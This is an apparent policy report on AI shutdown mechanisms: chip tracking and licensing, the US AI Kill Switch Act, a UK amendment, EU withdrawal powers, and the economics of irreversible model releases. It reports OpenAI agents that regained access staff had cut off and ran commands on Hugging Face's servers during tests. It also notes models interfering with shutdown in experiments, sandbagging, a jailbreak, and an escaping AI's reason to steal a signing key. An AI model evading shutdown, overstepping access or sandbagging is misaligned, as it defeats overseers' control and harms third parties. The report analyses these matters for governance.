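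Methods for locating chips are further advanced. One measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Google's parent company, Alphabet, already uses something similar to protect its own AI chips from theft.

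### The state of US law in December 2026

American lawmakers have concentrated on locating chips rather than disabling them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent smuggling to China. Under its text, the act cannot be read as requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

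In July 2026 it looked likely that the Senate would add the Act to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the text released on 8 December would require businesses to track their chips, give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, and press US allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The House could vote on the bill within days.

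The tracking rules may take years to have their full effect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version gave the Commerce Department one year to require basic safeguards on exported chips, up from 180 days in the original bill. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the final law kept those deadlines, basic safeguards might not be required until December 2027, and stronger ones not until about the end of 2030.

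Rehman also criticises the committee's version for allowing "periodic" inspections. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips elsewhere, so Rehman wants some visits to be unannounced, as nuclear inspections can be. The same version allowed but did not require the department to record every exported chip's location and user. Such a record would be valuable for checking compliance with a future treaty.

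Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, planned a bill in 2025 to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. He now intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and a check before the chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

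### Objections from makers and buyers

Nvidia opposes any remote off switch in its chips. In August 2025 it said that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", only vulnerabilities that engineers should remove (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A public licensing scheme would not be secret, but it would still create vulnerabilities. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could keep forbidden chips running, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down much of the world's computing. An AI system trying to escape control would have reason to try to steal the key.

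The industry's technical objections are less convincing, at least about tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, but he has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025, however, Nvidia had announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. None of this shows that a secure licensing system would be equally feasible.

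Foreign buyers worry instead that another country could switch off their computers. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in mid-2025 over claims that it could track, locate and remotely disable its chips. The claims threatened sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia hoped to sell in China. American allies have reason to worry too, since the June 2026 order against Anthropic also cut off British users. A licensing system under American control would let Washington cut off every model running on the chips it covered, including a country's own models.

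Buyers might choose chips without the controls. If enough did, the scheme would mostly restrict the countries that trusted it. The Center for a New American Security therefore says that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the controls. A possible compromise, which is not part of the Center's proposal as Axios describes it, would require several governments to approve any shutdown. That would protect buyers from a sudden American decision, but it would slow the response in an emergency and let one government block the shutdown.

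### Why rivals would have to agree

Vermeer chose his three measures partly because the United States might be able to carry them out alone. His analysis suggests that it would gain little by acting alone. A pulse attack could provoke nuclear retaliation, and an internet shutdown would need help from companies and governments abroad. He concludes that countries should coordinate before a crisis so that each can act quickly within its own borders. If they did, officials could use local measures that he left out of his study, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

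A planned halt needs even more cooperation. A country that stopped training advanced models while a rival continued might lose both the commercial race and its military advantage. Each side would want proof that the other had stopped, but inspections could expose military or commercial secrets. A chip moratorium avoids some of this difficulty because rivals can check a factory from outside.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that one country might impose a moratorium alone as a last resort, and that the threat of this could encourage rivals to reach an agreement. They do not explain how one country would enforce it. Enforcing it by disabling factories in another state could start a war, which is one of the dangers a halt is supposed to prevent.

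The American chip bills could supply some of the tools for an agreement, such as tracking technology and export records. But the bills are meant to keep advanced chips out of China, and a worldwide halt would need China's consent. China would have little reason to accept inspections of its data centres if it expected the United States to use the results to tighten the restrictions. The participants in RAND's exercise wanted to open a channel to China before a crisis, which would be a modest first step that requires neither country to give up any chips.

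## Laws that would let governments order a shutdown

A government that cannot get its rivals to agree to a halt can still pass laws for companies that do business in its own country. A bill before the US Congress would let the government order an AI company to shut down a system. British ministers have refused a similar power, and the European Commission already has one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

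Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain a working means of stopping their systems and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it.

The bill covers companies that operate an advanced system, or a product built on one, and offer it to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. A system counts as advanced if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that few companies will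 reach the revenue threshold. Bhargava thinks the bill is aimed at leading developers and the firms that first build products on their models, not ordinary businesses that use ChatGPT or Gemini.

The $100 million test would become weaker if computing got cheaper. After a 40% drop in prices, a system that once took $150 million of computing to develop would cost $90 million and fall outside the definition, although it would be no less dangerous. The department could correct for this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year.

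Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to write rules requiring each company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use that poses a risk, and shut the system down completely. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) states that the bill would establish this graduated response, but the bill's text only requires the department to consider it.

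The secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to keep the model weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which the department would then verify. Keeping the weights would let investigators study what went wrong and let the company restore the model if the order was a mistake. But a dangerous model would still exist, and someone might steal it.

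A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would need to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million a year would lose all of it in 25 days. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still profit from disobeying. But the department could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to order the company to comply.

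The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. He should be well placed to reintroduce it, because he will then hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, who will have the majority.

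### Testing the bill on the events of June and July

The bill's definitions fit neither the Hugging Face incident nor the June order against Anthropic well, though Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

| Covered incident | Hugging Face, July 2026 | The flaw behind the June order |
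|---|---|---|
| A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | Doubtful: agents regained access that staff had cut off, but staff had not yet tried to shut them down | No |
| Unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage | No reported harm on this scale | No reported harm |
| A system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Doubtful: the agents left many traces | No |
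| Loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Yes, unless the exclusion for testing applies | Doubtful |

The bill covers all four kinds of incident only when they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. The government could argue that the July tests no longer met this definition once the agents reached the internet, and that nobody had arranged a test on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that its agents were still in "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

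The bill is also unclear about which models it covers. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude the unreleased research model that did most of the damage. But OpenAI might fall under the bill because of the products it sells, and would then have to be able to stop any "covered technology" it had, perhaps including unreleased models.

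It is also unclear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately or to all of a company's advanced systems together. If it applies to each model, it excludes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, because the test uses the previous year's revenue and neither was on sale in 2025. The law would then not cover a new model during its first months of use, when people know least about it. If the test applies to all of a company's advanced systems together, OpenAI and Anthropic both meet it easily. The department could settle this when it updates the definitions, but it would be safer for Congress to do so in the bill.

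Even on the broadest reading, the bill would probably not have stopped the July attack much sooner. It would give a company fifteen days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. If that period had begun with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, a day after its agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. If it had begun when OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July, the day after staff started stopping the tests. OpenAI could already stop its own tests, but its staff did not see the need. The bill would have helped more if it had required the company to practise recognising an emergency.

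The June order concerned a jailbreak. Fable 5 did what a user asked while Amazon's researchers were testing it, so the exclusion probably applies here too. Calling it a loss of control would be a considerable stretch, though an official might do so because the bill's definition includes acting against a developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context". The bill also would not have prevented the June order, because it leaves export law unchanged and the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter.

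In other respects the bill is very broad, because only one of the four kinds of incident has to involve harm. If products in everyday use interfered with shutdown even occasionally, as some models have in experiments, companies might have to report many trivial incidents, each of which could in principle justify an order.

Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on oversight of advanced AI. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add provisions on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face incident. Containment rules could address dangerous tests before any agent escaped, which Lieu's bill does not attempt to do.

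### Britain's proposed last-resort powers

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to add a shutdown power to a government bill on cyber security. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one.

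To order a shutdown under the clause, a minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause's examples include large-scale disruption to essential services and severe harm to human life. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days.

Colgan and colleagues complain that proposals of this kind settle who decides on a stop but neglect how to carry it out. The British clause largely avoids this fault. Data-centre operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, set up a secure channel for receiving orders, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. An operator could have asked the High Court to cancel any government enforcement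 measures against it or award compensation.

Eleven other MPs from several parties backed the clause, as did the campaign group ControlAI. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said the clause would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. But the clause applies only to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it probably wouldn't cover a developer's unreleased model. The American bill might not cover one either.

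The House of Commons debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the American order cut British users off from Fable 5. In the debate, published in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah cited that order as a reason to worry about relying on foreign suppliers. MPs voted on three amendments but not on new clause 12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Commons then passed the bill without the clause.

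In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel cited the Hugging Face incident and urged the House of Lords to take up the idea. The incident was a poor example, because the clause would have given ministers control over OpenAI's tests only if the company had run them in a British data centre. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar amendment in the Lords and called it a "vital safety net".

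The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or developers abroad built another, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report, describes his view that one country cannot make such a switch work without the cooperation of AI companies and control of the whole infrastructure.

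Many of the models that British people use run abroad, where a British minister cannot turn them off. This limits what a British shutdown power could achieve, but the clause could still be useful without stopping every dangerous system. If an agent were attacking hospitals from rented machines in London, shutting down those machines could help even if the same model was still running in Virginia.

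In October the government proposed its own amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed regulations and consultation with industry will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. The government had earlier argued that dangerous models abroad were beyond its reach, but it was now seeking authority over the companies that make them.

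### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026. It does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model since.

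The Commission can act where it considers a measure necessary and appropriate. It does not have to wait for an incident like those in the American bill, so a badly flawed safeguard might be enough. But the procedure suits ordinary regulation better than emergencies. Before asking for a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the developer can offer commitments to reduce the risk.

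The developer of a hosted model could comply with a European withdrawal order by blocking customers in the EU and continuing to serve everyone else. That is easier than separating users by nationality, which the June order required Anthropic to do. For an open-weight model, the Commission could do little more than make the developer stop distributing the file.

### California after SB 1047

California came close to requiring an off switch in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, developers would have needed a way to shut it down fully, along with every copy they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

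Wiener tried again in 2025 with a less demanding bill, SB 53. It mainly required developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law does not require companies to maintain a means of shutdown or let the state order a shutdown, but its reporting rules may give officials early warning of a dangerous system.

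Congress could limit what California does next. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as risk disclosure and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary in November under which states could instead keep laws that protect people better than the federal rules. Lieu also opposes federal rules that would prevent states from going further.

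### Could a government abuse the power?

To order a shutdown under Lieu's bill, the secretary would have to identify a covered incident, consult two other senior officials, choose a proportionate response and report to Congress, and a court could later overturn the order. The headline of Charles (2026), *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, overstates this power in saying the government could shut down AI "on a whim". Commerce Secretary Lutnick faced fewer formal checks in June than the bill would impose.

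But the safeguards give a company only weak protection once it has been ordered to shut down. The secretary who issued the order would also decide whether to reconsider it, and could refuse by doing nothing. A company with a good case could lose a week of business waiting for an answer, and more if it had to go to court. The phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" could also describe many ordinary software faults, which would give a hostile official many possible grounds for an order.

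Congress could reduce this danger without delaying a real emergency stop by letting the order take effect at once but expire after a few days unless a judge confirmed it. It could also provide compensation for mistaken orders, as the British clause did for operators who went to the High Court. If the new power is meant to replace improvised orders like the one in June, Congress would also have to restrict the use of export law to issue them.

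### Harm to services that depend on the model

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown could disrupt businesses that rely on the model. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider, when it writes the rules, whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. One of the suggested measures is moving a service to an earlier version of the model. But the company would warn users only after receiving the order, so a hospital that used the model to schedule operations would need to have a backup ready before then.

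Britain's clause could have caused wider disruption because it allowed ministers to close a whole data centre, including computers used by other tenants. It also allowed them to stop only the AI system, which would usually be the better choice if the operator could separate it from everything else in the building.

Bhargava says that some companies are already asking AI suppliers for contracts that let the customer stop a system that has gone wrong. Such a contract would let the customer act without waiting for a government, but it would not provide a substitute for the system.

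### Attackers and the off switch

An off switch also gives attackers something to target. During the Commons debate, the chair of Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy said Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Someone with access to those switches might have been able to stop much of a country's public transport.

Lieu's bill would give attackers few new ways in, because the government would send an order and the company would carry it out with its own controls, which developers of hosted models already have. The main new risk is a forged order, which the identity checks Perez recommends would help prevent. Britain's clause would have created a more serious risk by requiring new shutdown equipment in data centres, though it would also have required secure communications and regular exercises.

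### Would developers move abroad?

Some people fear that strict national rules will help foreign rivals. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), a record of a House of Lords debate in January, Lord Markham argued that a one-sided moratorium would restrict Britain while hostile states and terrorists carried on. But he supported research into kill switches, and said that if Britain found a way to build one, it should offer it to the world.

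Markham was right to treat the two policies differently. A moratorium stops a company from developing its product, whereas a shutdown requirement lets it continue if it can shut the product down. Bhargava expects opposition to Lieu's bill because the controls it requires are expensive to build, especially into existing systems. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that reliable controls will help companies win customers, just as good brakes let people drive faster. The contracts Bhargava describes suggest that some customers want such controls.

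The American bill is not limited to companies based in the United States, so a company would not escape it just by moving its headquarters. A developer that moved abroad would still have reason to comply if it wanted to keep its American customers. Britain has a smaller market and less influence over where companies build their models, so the objection that developers would leave is stronger there.

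A developer could more easily avoid the American bill by publishing its model's weights and letting others run the model. It might then earn too little from hosting to meet the revenue test, and an order to the developer could not stop the copies run by others. Lieu's argument for passing the bill in 2026, in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), concerned "advanced closed-weight models", which their developers can still switch off. The law might also encourage some customers to choose open-weight models, as Stamos said the June order had.

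## How risk frameworks weigh harm that cannot be undone

Governments would use a shutdown law mainly after a company had released a system. Before then, the developer can still decide to withhold it, and the largest developers have written frameworks for making that decision. Most people would take more care over a release that nobody can withdraw than over one that the developer can quickly switch off. In the 1970s, economists gave a precise reason for this extra care, which applies even to people who don't particularly dislike risk.

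### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper that year by the French economist Claude Henry examined irreversible choices, such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who builds now cannot get the wilderness back, while one who waits can still build later and may by then know what the land is worth unspoilt. Building now gives up that choice, so the value of keeping it open is a hidden cost of building. Arrow and Fisher called this value quasi-option value.

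The same reasoning applies to releasing an AI model. In an invented example, a model is worth 10 to society in each of two periods. But it has a 20% chance of containing a hidden flaw, in which case using it in the second period does 60 of damage instead. Before the second period begins, everyone will know whether the model has the flaw.

| Choice | If the model is safe (80%) | If the model has the flaw (20%) | Average value |
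|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, withdraw it if it has the flaw | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Release now with no way to withdraw it | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Wait one period, release only if it is safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth more than the irreversible release, even though an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the release because its average value is positive. If the developer can withdraw the model without loss, it should release at once.

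Many real releases can be withdrawn, but only at a substantial loss. If withdrawing the model loses c, releasing now is worth 18 − 0.2c on average, which is better than waiting if c is below 50. That loss grows when users come to depend on a model, as some did on GPT-4o, so a release can become less reversible over time.

With the same stakes, an irreversible release is better than waiting if the chance of a flaw is below about 17%, and its average value is positive up to about 29%. Between those two figures, the release would pass the ordinary test even though the developer ought to postpone it.

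Economists measure the value of waiting in more than one way. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the gain over the best choice open to someone who must commit immediately. In the example, that is 8 − 6 = 2. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines it as the value of the information that will arrive to someone who has already decided not to commit yet. That is 8, because without the information this person would never release the model, since releasing it blindly in the second period would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4.

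Fisher stresses that the information is valuable only to someone who can still act on it, and that delay is valuable only if it brings information. The OECD chapter concludes that if people cannot resolve their ignorance, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". Suppose the flaw shows up only when people use the model. A developer that waits will know no more in the second period than in the first, so it will never release the model and will get nothing. Releasing now is worth 6, so it is the better choice even if it is irreversible.

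Between these extremes, testing might find the flaw some of the time. If tests catch a flawed model with probability λ and the developer releases any model that passes, waiting is worth 12λ − 4. This exceeds 6 only if λ is above about 83%, so a delay with mediocre tests can be worse than no delay.

The value of waiting may also matter less than getting the basic estimates right. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them, but made much less difference than pricing their benefits properly. The AI example is just as sensitive to the damage estimate, and nobody can estimate the damage from a future AI model to within a third. If the flaw did 40 of damage rather than 60, the irreversible release would be worth 10, which is more than waiting would be worth.

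### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists who study AI disagree about how fast society should adopt it, in large part because they have different views of how people learn about the dangers.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which different industries adopt a risky technology while society learns about its dangers. They found that the best path is gradual and typically convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because progress also raises the potential damage.

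In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that adoption is harder to reverse once many industries depend on the new tools. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest combining a tax with rules that at first restrict the technology to low-risk industries.

In their model, people learn simply because time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of AI's effects. Laboratory tests suit products that behave the same way in the laboratory as outside it, such as drugs, but are less useful for harms that depend on how millions of people change their behaviour. For example, a chatbot might discourage students by making it easier to cheat in exams,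 or help them by tutoring each of them, and schools may have to use it to find out which.

In Gans's model, people discover a harm only through use, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of possible users who have adopted the technology. The table applies the model to stakes like those above. AI brings a benefit of 10 per period if it is harmless and a loss of 60 per period if it is harmful, this time in both periods, and future gains count as much as present ones. Each entry is the best level of adoption in the first period.

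| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn anything | People learn by use and can withdraw | People learn by use and cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | 75% |
| 15% | None | Full | 47% |
| 20% | None | Full | None |
| 30% | None | None | None |

When people can withdraw the technology, being able to learn from using it is a reason to adopt it sooner. At a 20% chance of harm, full adoption loses 4 on average in the first period but gains 8 in the second, because by then everyone knows whether to continue. If they can't withdraw it, the chance to learn leads an optimist who would have adopted it everywhere to adopt it less widely, and a mild pessimist who would have refused it to try it on a limited scale.

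Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman more than their conclusions suggest. In Gans's model, too, optimists should delay if adoption is irreversible and time alone reveals the danger. They disagree about the facts, namely which harms testers can find before release and which releases a developer can take back.

Gans assumes that a period without visible harm is reassuring, which is risky when harms are slow or hard to see. GPT-4o was on the market for eleven months before its flattery became notorious, and OpenAI's staff saw signs of their agents' misconduct for weeks in 2026 without recognising how serious it was. Gans also focuses on job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and sets aside catastrophic risks from much more general AI. Learning by use is a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic.

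A developer can sometimes learn from use without exposing everyone. If the flaw in the first example shows up only in use, and a release to 10% of users is enough to reveal it, an irreversible release on that scale is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 on average, compared with 6 for a full release and 0 for waiting. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments of this kind instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. This method is least helpful for open-weight models and for flaws so rare that a small trial will miss them.

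In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can expand its use of a technology but never reduce it. The company knows at least as much about the dangers as the regulator, but may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the technology may expand in each period, and the regulator revises it as evidence arrives.

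A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows does so because it values keeping its options open, and that restraint benefits society too. The regulator therefore needs to stop only companies that would go too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the rules that offer this guarantee, a speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. But to set the cap, the regulator must already have a reasonable estimate of how likely and how bad the harm is. It must also be able to measure how far a technology has expanded, which is difficult once people run copies on their own machines.

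### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

AI companies' frameworks rarely use this kind of calculation. They set thresholds for what a model can do and list the precautions that each threshold triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes irreversibility in its criteria for the dangers the company tracks most closely. A danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition covers harm that people feel immediately and harm that becomes inevitable because nobody can feasibly remedy it.

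The "or" weakens the condition considerably, because a danger can meet it without being irreversible. A sudden cyberattack qualifies even if the victims can restore everything from backups. An irreversible harm does not always qualify, because OpenAI also requires the harm to be severe, meaning that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The deaths described in the GPT-4o lawsuits are irreversible but fall far below that threshold. OpenAI also removed persuasion from this version of the framework, saying it did not fit the criteria, and deals with it under other policies.

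Requiring a danger to be measurable fits poorly with economic reasoning, because waiting is most valuable when a danger is uncertain and people are about to learn more about it, which is often before anyone has a good test for it. OpenAI partly covers this gap with a second list of dangers that need more research. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. If OpenAI finds sandbagging that it cannot overcome, it is supposed to assume a conservative upper estimate of the model's abilities.

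Three kinds of ability passed the test: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. OpenAI chose to measure self-improvement as its own category partly because it considered the risk "potentially irremediable". AI progress might accelerate until people could no longer keep track of new dangers or control the system.

Whether harm can be undone has much less effect on which safeguards the framework requires. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold, both based on what a model can do. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. The framework sets the same standard for two models that are equally good at hacking, even if the likely harms from one would be harder to repair.

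Publishing a model's weights comes closest to an exception. OpenAI lists it among the changes that can require a new assessment, and adjusts its tests to the access outsiders will have. Before releasing weights, it may retrain the model as an attacker would and test the result, as it did before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. OpenAI therefore tests more thoroughly for danger before an irreversible release, but its framework does not lower the amount of danger it will accept.

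Another clause allows OpenAI to reduce its own requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the competitor has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. If the competitor's model is open-weight, the added danger is permanent, so the reason for lower standards may never go away.

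OpenAI applied the framework's highest level, Critical, for the first time in 2026. The 2025 text required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted at the time that those safeguards did not yet exist. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical for hacking, and on 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra*.

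OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that some of Astra's training and testing met the company's strictest security requirements and continued. A significant number of other tasks remained paused until they met the same requirements. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Astra's hacking ability triggered these measures, without OpenAI having to judge whether the resulting harm could be undone.

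Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. If the documents are required during training, the company has to decide whether to continue while it still holds every copy of the model.

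### European law and the Code of Practice

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. It also defines loss of control to include being unable to shut a model down. But when OpenAI decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, it considers two features of the harm, its scale and its probability, so permanence would count only as part of scale.

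The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, mentions irreversibility explicitly. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and the code lists features that help identify them, including harm that would be difficult or impossible to reverse. A developer might therefore have to study a risk it would otherwise have ignored. But the developer then decides whether to accept that risk using tiers it has defined itself, and the code does not set a stricter tier for permanent harm.

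The AI Act itself gives irreversibility more legal force, mostly for particular uses of AI rather than for general-purpose models. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the list of high-risk ones, which face stricter rules. When it does, it must consider how easily people can correct or reverse the system's results, and it may not count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Suppose one system wrongly rejects an insurance claim that a clerk can approve the next day, and another wrongly tells a hospital to send a patient home. The Commission would have more reason to list the second, even if both made the same number of mistakes.

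Under another provision, Article 60, a company must meet a list of requirements before it tests a high-risk system in real conditions outside an official test scheme. One is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. This comes close to the economists' advice, since it allows learning by use only where the results are reversible.

The Act also uses the word in its reporting rules. A "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure counts as a serious incident, and a company must report it within two days, compared with fifteen for most other serious incidents. Two days into a power failure, it may still be unclear whether the damage is permanent, and a company that expects to repair it could argue that the shorter deadline does not apply. A company can easily correct a mistaken report, so the law could safely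 have required early reports of any serious disruption.

The Commission's power to order a recall, like its American and British counterparts, comes into play only after release.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NIST

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy distinguished between two kinds of failure. If the company could not make a dangerous model safe enough to offer to customers, it would replace the model with a weaker one until the safeguards were ready. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would delete them. Replacing a model is reversible, while deleting the weights destroys a very expensive asset. But a theft would be permanent too, and unlike deletion, it would be outside Anthropic's control.

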